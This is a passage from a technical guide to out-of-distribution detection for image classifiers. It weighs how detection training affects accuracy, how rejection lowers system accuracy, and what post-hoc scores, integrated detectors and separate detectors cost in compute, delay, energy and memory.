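A team choosing among the three designs can reasonably train the ordinary classifier, the integrated version and the separate detector three times each, as a minimum. Post-hoc scores need no further training, so the team can try every score on its shortlist with both the ordinary and the integrated classifier. If it has outlier data, it can also pair the discriminator from a jointly trained network with the ordinary classifier, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, to see whether it can keep the existing classifier unchanged.

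## Measuring the effect on classification accuracy

Adding a post-hoc score or a separate detector doesn't change the classifier's weights, so its predicted class for each image stays the same. ReAct and ASH alter the features, so keeping the predictions unchanged requires taking the class from the original logits and using the altered logits only for the score. Training the classifier for detection changes its weights and some of its predictions. Accuracy usually rises or falls by less than a percentage point, though a few methods reduce it far more.

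When a detector rejects inputs, the system gives fewer correct answers even if the classifier is unchanged. A team therefore has to measure accuracy for both the classifier alone and the classifier with the detector.

### Why a detection loss can lower accuracy

In theory, training on outliers shouldn't change which known class ranks first. Under outlier exposure, the ideal network adds the same amount, $(1 - p(i \mid x))/K$, to every class's probability, which keeps the classes in the same order. With a background class, the ideal network multiplies every known class's probability by the same factor, which also preserves the order. For energy fine-tuning, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a network can reach the ideal energy score and the ideal class probabilities at the same time. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from how real networks learn from limited data.

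In *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) identify three reasons why training a classifier on outliers can harm its in-distribution learning, which they call contradictory gradients, false likelihood and distribution shift.

Contradictory gradients arise when the detection loss pushes a logit in the opposite direction from the one classification needs. Under outlier exposure, the gradient of the outlier term for class i is

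$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose a ten-class network assigns a photograph of a wolf a probability of 91% for "dog" and 1% for each other class. The gradient for the "dog" logit is 0.81, so training lowers that logit, as it should. The gradient for the "truck" logit is −0.09, so training raises that logit on a picture of a wolf. Lowering the "dog" logit may also weaken the evidence for "dog" in photographs of real dogs, because wolves and dogs share features such as fur and pointed ears.

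Energy fine-tuning has a conflict on the ID images themselves. The classification loss lowers the logits of the wrong classes, while the energy term raises every logit in proportion to its probability. Take the CIFAR-10 image from earlier with an energy score of 11.19, a margin of 23 and a weight of 0.1, and suppose the network gives a wrong class 90% and the correct class 10%. These are the upward pushes on the two logits:

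| Source of the push | Correct class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| Energy term | +0.24 | +2.13 |
| Total | +1.14 | +1.23 |

The wrong class's lead over the correct class grows. As the score rises towards the margin, the energy term weakens and the classification loss dominates again, so the conflict between them probably delays corrections more often than it prevents them.

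False likelihood occurs when an input gets a high logit for a class without being close to that class. This can happen because a linear layer measures how far the features lie on one side of a boundary. If a class is centred at z = 1 and its logit is z − 0.5, a typical member gets a logit of 0.5, while an outlier at z = 10 gets 9.5. Losses that treat the logit as a measure of familiarity therefore optimize the wrong quantity. This explains missed outliers better than it explains lost accuracy.

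Distribution shift is a side effect of training a classifier to give outliers uniform probabilities. Uniform probabilities are easiest to produce midway between the classes, so outlier exposure moves outlier features towards the middle of the feature space. Wu and colleagues simulated this with two classes in two dimensions and found that outliers starting far from both classes could end up among the ID features. The network then has to produce confident predictions for ID inputs and uniform probabilities for outliers with nearly identical features.

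### A remedy and what it fixes

Their remedy, in-distribution compatible outlier exposure (ICE), replaces the final linear layer with a learned centre for each class and a learned covariance matrix that all the classes share. The new logit for class k, $h_k$, is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the features to that class's centre. Training adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

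$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = -h_y \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}} = -\log\left(1 - e^{\max_k h_k}\right)$$

The ID term pulls each image towards the centre of its own class and leaves the other logits alone. The outlier term pushes each outlier directly away from the nearest class instead of towards the middle. An outlier's loss is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 from the nearest centre and only 0.05 at a squared distance of 3, so the term has little effect once the outlier is far enough away.

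The experiments used the CIFAR datasets, with Tiny Images as outliers. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs and training from scratch 100.

| Training | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | – | 95.11% | 76.01% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.23% | 94.88% | 75.82% |
| Energy loss | 95.88% | 94.13% | 75.75% |
| ICE | 96.02% | 96.38% | 77.74% |

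Training a classifier from scratch with outlier exposure or the energy loss reduced its accuracy somewhat, but fine-tuning with them did not. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning's smaller learning rate, which started at 0.01 instead of 0.1. The fine-tuned classifiers were somewhat worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Further runs on CIFAR-10 suggest that contradictory gradients matter most of the three causes. Giving the energy method the new final layer, which addresses only false likelihood, left accuracy at 93.95%, no better than before. Keeping the ordinary linear layer but replacing the energy loss with a binary loss that has no contradictory gradients raised accuracy to 95.81%, about three quarters of the way from the energy loss to ICE. Removing the ID term from ICE dropped accuracy to 90.44%, so the outlier term alone lowers accuracy considerably.

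None of these runs combined the new final layer with training on ID images alone. Pulling images towards their class centres might improve accuracy without any outliers, so it's unclear how much of ICE's gain over the ordinary classifier comes from the outlier data.

### How a detection loss can raise accuracy

A network trained on outliers can also learn features that help it classify. A network that must reject wolves and foxes has to learn what sets dogs apart from them, and the same details may help it tell dogs from cats. Bitterwolf and colleagues think better features are the most likely reason for the gains they found.

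Outliers can also act as regularisation, meaning they discourage a network from relying on accidental patterns in its training set. Suppose most airplanes in the training set appear against a blue sky. A network could score well by predicting "airplane" for any image with a lot of blue. If the outliers include kites, seagulls and blue walls, that shortcut increases the training loss, and the network has to rely more on wings and engines.

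Extra training tasks that don't use outliers, such as rotation prediction, can have the same two effects. But they also take up capacity and training time that the classifier could have used to learn the classes, so overall they could raise or lower accuracy.

### Accuracy in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues report in-distribution (ID) accuracy next to their detection results. The first row applies to every post-hoc score because they all use the same ordinary classifier.

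| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 77.25% | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| Confidence branch | 76.59% | 85.92% | 75.63% |
| Rotation prediction | 76.03% | 86.37% | 76.55% |
| Generalized ODIN | 74.46% | 84.56% | 74.85% |
| Logit normalisation | 76.34% | 86.04% | 76.45% |
| CSI | 61.60% | not tested | not tested |
| Outlier exposure | 76.84% | 85.82% | not tested |

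Every method lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure lowers it by 0.41 points, which may be due to chance, since the standard deviation across its three runs is 0.42. Generalized ODIN lowers it by 2.8 points, far more than that variation, and is also less accurate than the ordinary classifier on the other datasets.

CSI trains the network to tell images apart from strongly altered copies of themselves. It lost almost 16 points of accuracy with 100 classes, but only four on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary classifier scored 95.06%. UDG, which trains on outlier data, lost under three points on CIFAR-10 but 18 on ImageNet-200. A small accuracy loss on ten classes therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss on 100 or 200.

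On ImageNet-1K, the networks trained with rotation prediction and logit normalisation are more accurate than the ordinary classifier by 0.37 and 0.27 points. These gains are hard to interpret, because each comes from a single run and the retrained networks may have had 30 extra epochs of fine-tuning, which might have improved the ordinary classifier by as much.

Augmentation raised accuracy more than any of the detection methods did, but not every augmentation helped. AugMix, which also improved detection on ImageNet-1K, reached 77.63% accuracy on that dataset and 87.01% on ImageNet-200. StyleAugment, which changes the artistic style of the training images, lowered accuracy to 74.68% and 83.41%, respectively.

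Two methods in the benchmark, CIDER and NPOS, have no accuracy figure. They train a network that produces features but has no final classification layer, and their published code doesn't include a way to measure ID accuracy. A team considering either method would have to add a classifier and test its accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

Bitterwolf and colleagues found small improvements in accuracy, unlike OpenOOD, which mostly found small losses. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 77.16% to 77.35% when the classifier shared a network with the discriminator. That is 19 more correct answers on 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. Their other experiments are more informative because they vary the outlier data but keep most of the training the same.

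| ID data | Outlier data | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Background class | Shared discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.84% | 94.80% | 94.51% | 94.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 95.16% | 95.06% | 95.21% | 95.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 94.84% | 95.74% | 95.63% | 96.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.96% | 75.78% | 75.21% | 75.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 77.16% | 77.19% | 77.61% | 77.35% |
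| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 75.96% | 76.73% | 75.82% | 76.52% |
| Nine groups of ImageNet animals | Other ImageNet classes | 96.34% | 97.10% | 97.50% | 97.59% |

Using house numbers as outliers never raises accuracy by more than a hundredth of a point, since learning to recognise digits does little to help a network recognise frogs or ships. The largest gains mostly come from outliers that resemble the ID images in everything but content. In the last row, the shared discriminator makes about a third fewer mistakes than the ordinary classifier. OpenOOD's outliers for the CIFAR datasets are photographs from ImageNet, a different source than the CIFAR images, so it makes sense that they helped accuracy less.

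The energy loss is the exception in these experiments. After ten epochs of fine-tuning with OpenImages, accuracy fell from 95.16% to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100. But Liu and colleagues' networks, fine-tuned with Tiny Images, scored 95.22% and 75.70%, within half a point of the ordinary classifiers in that comparison. Bitterwolf and colleagues changed both the outliers and the augmentation when they transferred the method. The margins may also need retuning for new data, so copying the original paper's values of 23 and 5 is risky.

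Studies report different effects on accuracy even when they use the same outlier data. With CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images, outlier exposure raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the table above but lowered it by 0.2 points in the from-scratch runs of Wu and colleagues. The two studies used different network sizes and training schedules, and neither gives a range over repeated runs. With differences this small, a team can't count on a published gain carrying over to its own classifier. Cook and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy from the null space term.

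Measured accuracy also depends on how a study treats a background class. If a network assigns 40% to background and 30% to the highest-scoring known class, that known class may still be correct. Counting this case as a mistake mixes rejection with misclassification. ID accuracy, as defined here, ignores the background output and uses the highest-scoring known class.

### Known classes with a changed appearance

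A network can keep its accuracy on standard test images, which look like the training images, while getting worse on images that look different. Li and colleagues, in their critique of common detection methods, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. They tested both versions on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain other photographs of the same kinds of object, and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by over 10%, averaged over three training runs.

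The formula for outlier exposure may explain how this happens. Suppose a blurry photograph of a ship looks so unusual that $p(i \mid x)$ is only 0.05, though the network would assign 90% to "ship" and 10% to "truck" if it treated the image as in-distribution. The ideal probabilities are then 14% for "ship" and 10% for "truck". "Ship" still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 80 percentage points to four, and a small error in a real network is enough to reverse the order.

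Using ImageNet photographs as the outliers may have made the results worse. Many pictures in STL-10 and CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet, so the network could have learned to treat the style of ImageNet photographs as a sign of an outlier. This can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10-C has no ImageNet pictures.

Training with outliers seems to reduce accuracy much less on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues describe the loss there as significant too, but in OpenOOD, with the same type of network, outliers and number of epochs, accuracy fell only from 95.06% to 94.63%. A plankton laboratory that trains with outliers should therefore also test the new classifier on images from an older camera or from murkier water, or it may not discover the loss until conditions change.

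### Whether better accuracy brings better detection

Many researchers have assumed that making a classifier more accurate also improves its detection of OOD inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests this on its 56 ResNet-50 networks, none of which was trained specifically for detection. For each network, it averages the AUROC of all 21 detectors over eight OOD datasets.

Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard training recipe, and then declined slightly on average. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which lowers accuracy, so the improvement may be partly due to that training. SCALE and ReAct performed much worse on the more accurate networks, while GRAM hardly declined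 at all.

The study traces the decline to aggressive training recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. These recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. They also change the patterns of strong activation that ReAct and SCALE depend on.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 54 networks of nine architectures, using only the softmax score. AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, it varied more and depended more on the pretraining data. Anyone who adopts a new training recipe because it adds a point of accuracy should therefore retest detection, starting with scores based on distances or feature statistics.

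### The accuracy of the whole system

A detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs rejects the other 5%, including some that the classifier would have labeled correctly. Given 10,000 in-distribution inputs, the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, which has an accuracy of 77.25%, labels 7,725 correctly, and the detector rejects 500. The system loses one correct answer for each of those 500 that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

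| Rejected inputs the classifier had right | Correct answers delivered | Accuracy among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 386 of 500 | 7,339 (73.4%) | 77.3% |
| 150 of 500 | 7,575 (75.8%) | 79.7% |
| None | 7,725 (77.3%) | 81.3% |

In the top row, rejection is unrelated to whether the classifier was right, and the system's accuracy falls by almost four points. Most of the integrated detectors in OpenOOD reduce the network's accuracy by less than that. In the bottom row, the detector rejects only inputs the classifier got wrong, so the system's accuracy doesn't fall.

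Real scores come close to the top row or fall in between. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the softmax score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 85%. Nearest neighbours reached 63%, and GRAM reached 50%, which is no better than chance. So at the same rate of false alarms, GRAM rejects more correct answers than the softmax score does.

Counting the correct answers lost to rejection can reverse a comparison between designs. A network trained with outlier exposure had 76.84% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly below the ordinary classifier's. If 150 of the 500 inputs it rejected had been classified correctly, it would give 7,534 correct answers, 195 more than the ordinary classifier with a detector like GRAM.

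The softmax score has a matching weakness in that it separates OOD inputs poorly from misclassified ID inputs. Its AUROC was only 68% for these, compared with 91% for correctly classified ID inputs. GRAM's was 90% for both. This doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to avoid wrong answers, since misclassified inputs are worth rejecting anyway. But if a laboratory sends rejected images to an expert in search of new species, the expert would also get many ordinary copepods that were hard to classify.

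### Scoring misclassifications and outliers together

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose to measure both kinds of error at once. Their system computes two scores for each input. One estimates whether the input is in-distribution, the other whether the predicted class is right, and the system accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. An acceptance counts as a success only if the input is ID and the class is correct. Then

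$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct acceptances}}{\text{all acceptances}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct acceptances}}{\text{all ID inputs}}$$

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose 1,000 OOD inputs arrive along with the 10,000 ID inputs, and the system in the middle row of the last table accepts 400 of them. It then accepts 9,900 inputs in total and classifies 7,575 of them correctly. Precision is 76.5%, recall 75.8% and F1 76.1%. Now suppose that, with stricter thresholds, the system accepts only 8,500 ID inputs, 7,400 of which it classifies correctly, and 100 OOD inputs. Recall drops to 74.0%, but precision rises to 86.0% and F1 to 79.6%.

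The proposed measure, DS-F1 (for "double scoring"), is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. For each share of ID inputs accepted, a companion measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest achievable share of accepted inputs that are misclassified or OOD. It then averages these values, so a lower DS-AURC is better.

Joint scoring can settle cases where the separate measures conflict. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8%. It also helped one post-hoc score detect handwritten digits, but it made the classifier's softmax confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the same pair of scores, the CutMix classifier had a lower DS-F1 than the ordinary classifier on both near-OOD images (66.0% against 67.4%) and far-OOD images (55.9% against 57.1%).

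Two thresholds can't do worse than one on this measure, because a system can always set one of them to accept everything. A higher DS-F1 is therefore weak evidence that the second score is useful. A better test is to choose the thresholds on one set of OOD images and apply them to another. The researchers did this by choosing thresholds on CIFAR-10 and testing them on handwritten digits. The softmax score alone got an F1 of 24.4%, ReAct alone 24.9%, and the two together 26.0%. These figures are probably so low because the test contained many OOD images, which reduce precision. The best possible thresholds for the digits would have given the pair 31.9%, so most of the available improvement required knowing the OOD inputs in advance.

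The second score added almost nothing on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the best added detector raised F1 from 67.4% to 67.7%. A better training recipe, SURE+, improved results more. It combines heavy augmentation, weight averaging and a more stable form of optimisation. Without outlier data, it raised DS-F1 on the same images to about 70.7% and accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, so a team should match that proportion to what it expects in use. F1 also fixes the trade-off between wrong answers and unnecessary rejections. When one of these errors is much worse than the other, as in a clinic, explicit penalties like those in the skin-condition study are more suitable.

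### Protecting the accuracy of an existing classifier

The safest option is to freeze every layer of the finished classifier and train only a new detection output on its features. The class predictions then stay exactly the same, as long as the team also switches off updates in any batch normalisation layers. Many networks contain these layers, which update running averages of their inputs during training even if the weights are frozen. The team then has to check that the old and new networks give identical logits on a few hundred images.

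Stopping the detector's gradient offers similar protection when the classifier and the detector train together. The detector receives the shared features, but the training software blocks its gradient from reaching the layers that produced them, so the detector's training doesn't affect what the classifier learns.

Both methods give up the main advantage of an integrated detector, because training for detection can no longer shape the features. One compromise is to unfreeze only the last few layers, or to fine-tune everything with a small learning rate, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. A team that can run two networks can also keep its classifier and use the discriminator from a jointly trained one, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did.

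If the classifier's weights change, the team should decide beforehand how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Otherwise, it may excuse a loss of one point because detection improved by five. If the limit is half a point, for example, the team can train networks with several values of the detection weight λ, discard those that lose more than that on validation images, and choose the best detector among the rest.

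The test set has to be large enough to show whether the loss in accuracy is within the limit. Suppose that on 600 of 10,000 test images, one of the old and new classifiers is right and the other is wrong. The uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies is then about ±0.5 points, so a measured loss of 0.1 points could be a true loss of 0.6. With 40,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, the uncertainty falls to about ±0.25 points, and a measured loss of 0.1 would be safely within the limit.

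The average can also hide a large loss in one class. In a classifier with 100 equally common classes, one class could fall from 80% to 40% and lower the overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Setting a limit for each important class would catch such a loss, but it requires more test images of those classes. The team should set a second limit for the correct answers that remain after rejection, since users receive those.

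## Counting the cost at test time

Cook and colleagues argue that integrating the detector into the classifier spares a team from training and running a second model. This does save a lot of computation compared with a full second network, but almost none compared with a softmax or energy score on the existing classifier, because those scores don't need a second model either.

### The cost of one input

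Let C be the compute needed to run the classifier on one input, D the compute for a separate detector, and h the compute for a post-hoc score or a small detection output. Let r be the share of all inputs that the detector rejects. The last column of the table uses ResNet-50 as the classifier, ResNet-18 as the separate detector and r = 1%.

| Arrangement | Cost per input | Billions of multiply-adds |
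|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a post-hoc score or small detection output | C + h | 4.09 |
| Classifier and separate detector, both always running | C + D | 5.89 |
| Separate detector first, classifier only on accepted inputs | D + (1 − r)C | 5.85 |

A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. The ResNet-50 figure of 4.09 billion follows from the operation counts in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). For ResNet-18, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) gives 5.4 billion for a forward and a backward pass together. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so the forward pass alone takes about 1.8 billion. Some papers count the multiplication and the addition separately, which doubles their figures, so two papers' figures are comparable only if they use the same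 convention.

The computation h is tiny. A detection output with one unit needs 2,048 multiply-adds on ResNet-50's features, and the softmax score needs about 3,000 simple operations. Both are less than a millionth of C, so the difference between them doesn't matter. Small outputs also add little time when measured. In *FoMo X* (2026), two diagnostic outputs together added 36 billionths of a second per sample to a pretrained outlier detector that takes just under two microseconds, an increase of less than 2%.

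Null space analysis takes similarly little computation. In the experiment of Cook and colleagues, computing the ratio takes roughly 2,000 multiply-adds. A nearest-neighbour search over about 24,000 stored images of the five known classes, using the same 64 features, takes 1.5 million. Both take much less computation than the convolutional network that supplies the features.

Some integrated detectors need many more multiply-adds than C + h. Rotation prediction runs four copies of every image through the network, which takes 4C, or 16.4 billion multiply-adds in the example. That is almost three times as many as the classifier and the separate detector need together. Generalized ODIN and the confidence branch also need about 4C if they change the pixels before scoring.

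### When it pays to run the detector first

Running the detector first always takes less computation than running both models on every input, because the classifier does not run on rejected inputs. The saving is rC, or 0.04 billion multiply-adds in the example, which is 0.7% of the total.

Beating the single network is much harder. It requires

$$D + (1-r)C < C + h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D < rC + h$$

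When h is close to zero, the detector saves computation only if it rejects a share of inputs larger than D/C. For ResNet-18 in front of ResNet-50, that threshold is 44%. A detector that rejects only 1% of inputs saves computation only if it needs less than 0.041 billion multiply-adds, about 1/44 of what ResNet-18 needs. A detector as large as the classifier can never save computation by rejecting inputs.

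False alarms also count towards r. In the earlier example, the detector raised 575 alarms on 10,000 inputs, so r was 5.75%. The average computation would then fall to 5.65 billion, but most of the reduction would come from refusing to classify ordinary inputs.

The order matters more when most inputs are irrelevant. Suppose moving grass triggers a wildlife camera most of the time, and a ResNet-18 detector rejects 70% of its pictures. Each picture then takes an average of 1.8 + 0.3 × 4.09, or about 3.03 billion multiply-adds, a quarter less than running ResNet-50 on everything.

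A detector can also sit between two stages of one model. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests this with PEGASUS, which encodes a text and then generates a summary of it. The detector examines the encoded text, and if it rejects the text, the system skips the generation. The detector takes less than 20% of the combined time of encoder and detector, and the encoder takes about 10% of the model's total time. If encoding takes 10 units of time and generation 90, the detector therefore takes at most 2.5. It saves time overall once it rejects about 2.8% of texts, a much lower share than in the image example because the generation it can skip takes so long.

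### Delay, energy and memory

Running a separate detector in parallel with the classifier adds little delay, but it uses computation and energy on top of the classifier's. Suppose the classifier takes 10 milliseconds and the detector takes 6, and each has its own processor that draws an extra 10 watts while working. Together they still finish in about 10 milliseconds, but they use 160 millijoules per input instead of the 100 that the classifier uses alone.

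| Arrangement | Delay for an accepted input | Average energy per input |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a cheap score | 10 ms | 0.100 J |
| Both models in parallel | 10 ms | 0.160 J |
| Detector first, r = 1% | 16 ms | 0.159 J |

Running the detector first saves less than 1% of the energy used by the parallel arrangement, but accepted inputs take 60% longer. If the two models share a processor, they slow each other down, and the parallel arrangement can also take nearly 16 milliseconds.

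Some detectors need little computation but have to wait for data. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* proposes DART, which adds 0.02% to the computation of a ResNet-50 forward pass but normally compares inputs in batches of 200. A camera that takes one picture a second needs over three minutes to fill a batch. DART can also process one input at a time after a start-up set of 200 inputs, half of them OOD. With ImageNet as ID and photographs of places as OOD, processing inputs one at a time lowered its AUROC from 96.3% to 76.1%.

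*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trade-off. Tools that look for a change across a window of images worked well once they had enough images. Tools that score each image responded immediately but were only modestly accurate. A window-level alarm doesn't identify which image caused it, so it can't replace a detector that must judge each input.

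Memory includes the space for intermediate results as well as the weights. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), which uses OOD scores to find the best orientation for an input, one network took up only 5.6 MB but needed another 288 MB to process a batch of 16 inputs. Two networks can share this working space if they run in turn, but not if they run in parallel. Some published figures leave it out. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025), for example, trains a small network to imitate a larger one, which is a good way to reduce D, but it measures memory on a low-power Jetson Nano board by adding up only the tensors stored in the model.

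### What each post-hoc score adds

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* counts the extra computation and storage that several scores need on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last row shows a ResNet-18 running as a separate detector, for comparison.

| Method | Extra computation, as a share of one forward pass | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Under 0.0001% | None |
| ViM | 0.06% | 8.6 MB |
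| Nearest neighbours | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| MDS++, a form of Mahalanobis score | 113% | 25 MB |
| ODIN | 300% | 8 bytes |
| Separate ResNet-18 | 44% | About 47 MB |

Three of the scores need more arithmetic than the second network, so a team that chooses a post-hoc score only to avoid running two models could end up with a slower system.

ODIN's extra computation is the hardest to avoid. After the ordinary forward pass, it needs a backward pass to determine how to change the pixels, then another forward pass on the changed image. In total, this takes four times as much computation as classification alone. Macêdo and Ludermir also put the increase in delay and power consumption at a factor of four or more. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) avoids the second forward pass by approximating its result, but still needs gradients.

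Nearest-neighbour search compares each new image with all 1.28 million stored images, using 2,048 features per comparison, for a total of 2.6 billion multiply-adds. Storing only 1% of the images would lower the extra computation to about 0.6% and the storage to 105 MB, but a team would have to check how much worse detection becomes.

The MDS++ figure assumes a separate matrix calculation for each of the 1,000 classes. Since all classes share one covariance matrix, a program can instead rescale the new feature vector once and compare it with class means rescaled in advance. This takes 2,048 × 2,048 multiply-adds for the rescaling and 1,000 × 2,048 for the comparisons, or about 6.2 million in total. The overhead drops from 113% to 0.15%, and the distances are the same.

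A different way of counting can also make a method's overhead look small. *OODD* (2025) calls its overhead negligible because it compares each input with a queue of at most 2,048 stored vectors. That comparison takes about 0.1% of a ResNet-50 forward pass. But *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* also counts a stored sample of half the training images and puts the overhead at 32% and 5.3 GB.

### Ensembles and diffusion models

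An ensemble of M classifiers needs MC multiply-adds per image, so five ResNet-50 networks need 20.5 billion. They can run in parallel on five processors with little extra delay, but they still use five times the energy of one network. The skin-condition study got its best result with an ensemble. A clinic that handles a few hundred cases a day could easily run one, but a battery-powered camera that processes 30 frames a second probably couldn't.

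A diffusion detector runs its network once for each noise level it tests or each step of noise removal. With T steps, the total computation is C + TD. If the diffusion network is as large as the classifier and takes 50 steps, the system needs 51 times the computation of the classifier alone. Each step of noise removal depends on the previous one, so extra processors can't run the steps in parallel for a single image. A small diffusion model like DOoD reduces D but not T.

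RONIN repaints each detected object, so its running time also grows with the number of objects. A crowded street would take longer to check than an empty one, and a safety system has to allow for that extra time.

### Measured times

Operation counts don't translate directly into time, because some operations run faster than others on the same processor. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) timed several methods on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The energy score took 18.39 milliseconds per batch, including the forward pass.

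| Method | Time relative to the energy score |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.01 |
| ASH, three versions | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| SCALE | 1.05 |
| DICE | 1.51 |
| ODIN | 4.86 |

The figure for ODIN is somewhat above the factor of four expected from the operation counts. The figure for DICE, which switches off the less important weights in the final layer, is probably too high, because those weights can be chosen once in advance. The canonicalization study measured an overhead of only 2% to 12% for DICE.

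In the canonicalization study, nearest-neighbour search added 26% to the time on handwritten digits but only 4% on three-dimensional shapes. According to the paper, the search adds proportionally more time when the network is small and fast, and the network for digits took under a millisecond per input while the one for shapes took 36 milliseconds. But the store for digits was also 30 times larger, so the network's speed isn't the only reason. On a subset of ImageNet, searching only within the predicted class added less than 5% to the time. This is much less than the 64% increase in operation counts, partly because a graphics processor handles one large search very efficiently.

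A slower method doesn't guarantee better detection. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana found an average AUROC of 83.6% for ODIN, 84.0% for energy and 90.4% for SCALE. But *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) reports that slower methods tended to have a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10. In *TS-OOD* (2025), a benchmark for time series, one of the most accurate methods was also among the six fastest.

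A small separate detector can be fast enough for embedded hardware. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-SignalConsistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) checks sensor signals from train doors on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for vehicles and robots. Each check takes 4.98 milliseconds on average and 8.92 at most, while a door takes several seconds to open or close. At a power draw of 8 to 12 watts, an average check uses about 0.04 to 0.06 joules. These times don't carry over to cameras, because an image detector would have more data to process. Reporting the maximum time as well as the average is good practice, because a real-time system has to meet its deadline even on slow inputs.

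### A benchmark of three safety monitors

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, measured both cost and usefulness. They tested three monitors, ODIN, ALOOC and Outside-the-box, on 79 datasets that covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changes in appearance and adversarial attacks. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the image, using a separate model for each known class. Outside-the-box checks whether activations fall within the ranges seen in training.

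The classifier was LeNet, a small network with about 100,000 weights, running on a laptop processor.

| Monitor | Classification time | Monitoring time | Classifier size | Monitor size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 3.8 MB | 98.9 MB |
| Outside-the-box | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 4.3 MB | 6.4 MB |
| ODIN | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 2.0 MB | 1.5 MB |

Monitoring took 96% to 97% of the total time, but this share would be lower with a larger classifier. ODIN took 35 times as long as classification here. Its extra passes should take only about three times as long, so inefficient code probably accounts for most of the time. Each monitor also used a different software library, so their speeds are hard to compare.

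Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. On new classes, the monitors scored between 0.01 and 0.23. Some scores were higher, such as 0.81 for ALOOC on traffic signs with heavy snow, but no monitor was consistently better than the others.

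The monitors also spoiled good predictions. On familiar German traffic signs, adding one lowered the classifier's score on the same measure from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64.

This is a fair warning about installing a monitor without careful testing, but it is weaker evidence against the methods themselves. The researchers set ODIN's threshold at the lowest score of any training image, which should accept nearly all familiar inputs. But when Belgian signs were the unknown classes, ODIN rejected 99% of familiar German signs, so something was probably wrong with the threshold or the code. The Matthews coefficient depends on the threshold, so a badly set threshold can make a useful score look random.

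### Training costs

The ranking by test-time compute can reverse when training is included, because only an integrated detector requires retraining the classifier. A post-hoc score needs the least training compute, since even nearest neighbours needs only one forward pass over the training images to store their features.

Suppose a team already has a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. It can retrain it with outliers or train a ResNet-18 as a separate detector. Either way, it trains for 100 epochs and adds one outlier for every ID image. Each training image costs about three forward passes, so the two options compare as follows:

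| Option | Training, in multiply-adds | Extra cost per input in use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain ResNet-50 as an integrated detector | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | Almost none |
| Train a separate ResNet-18 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁹ |

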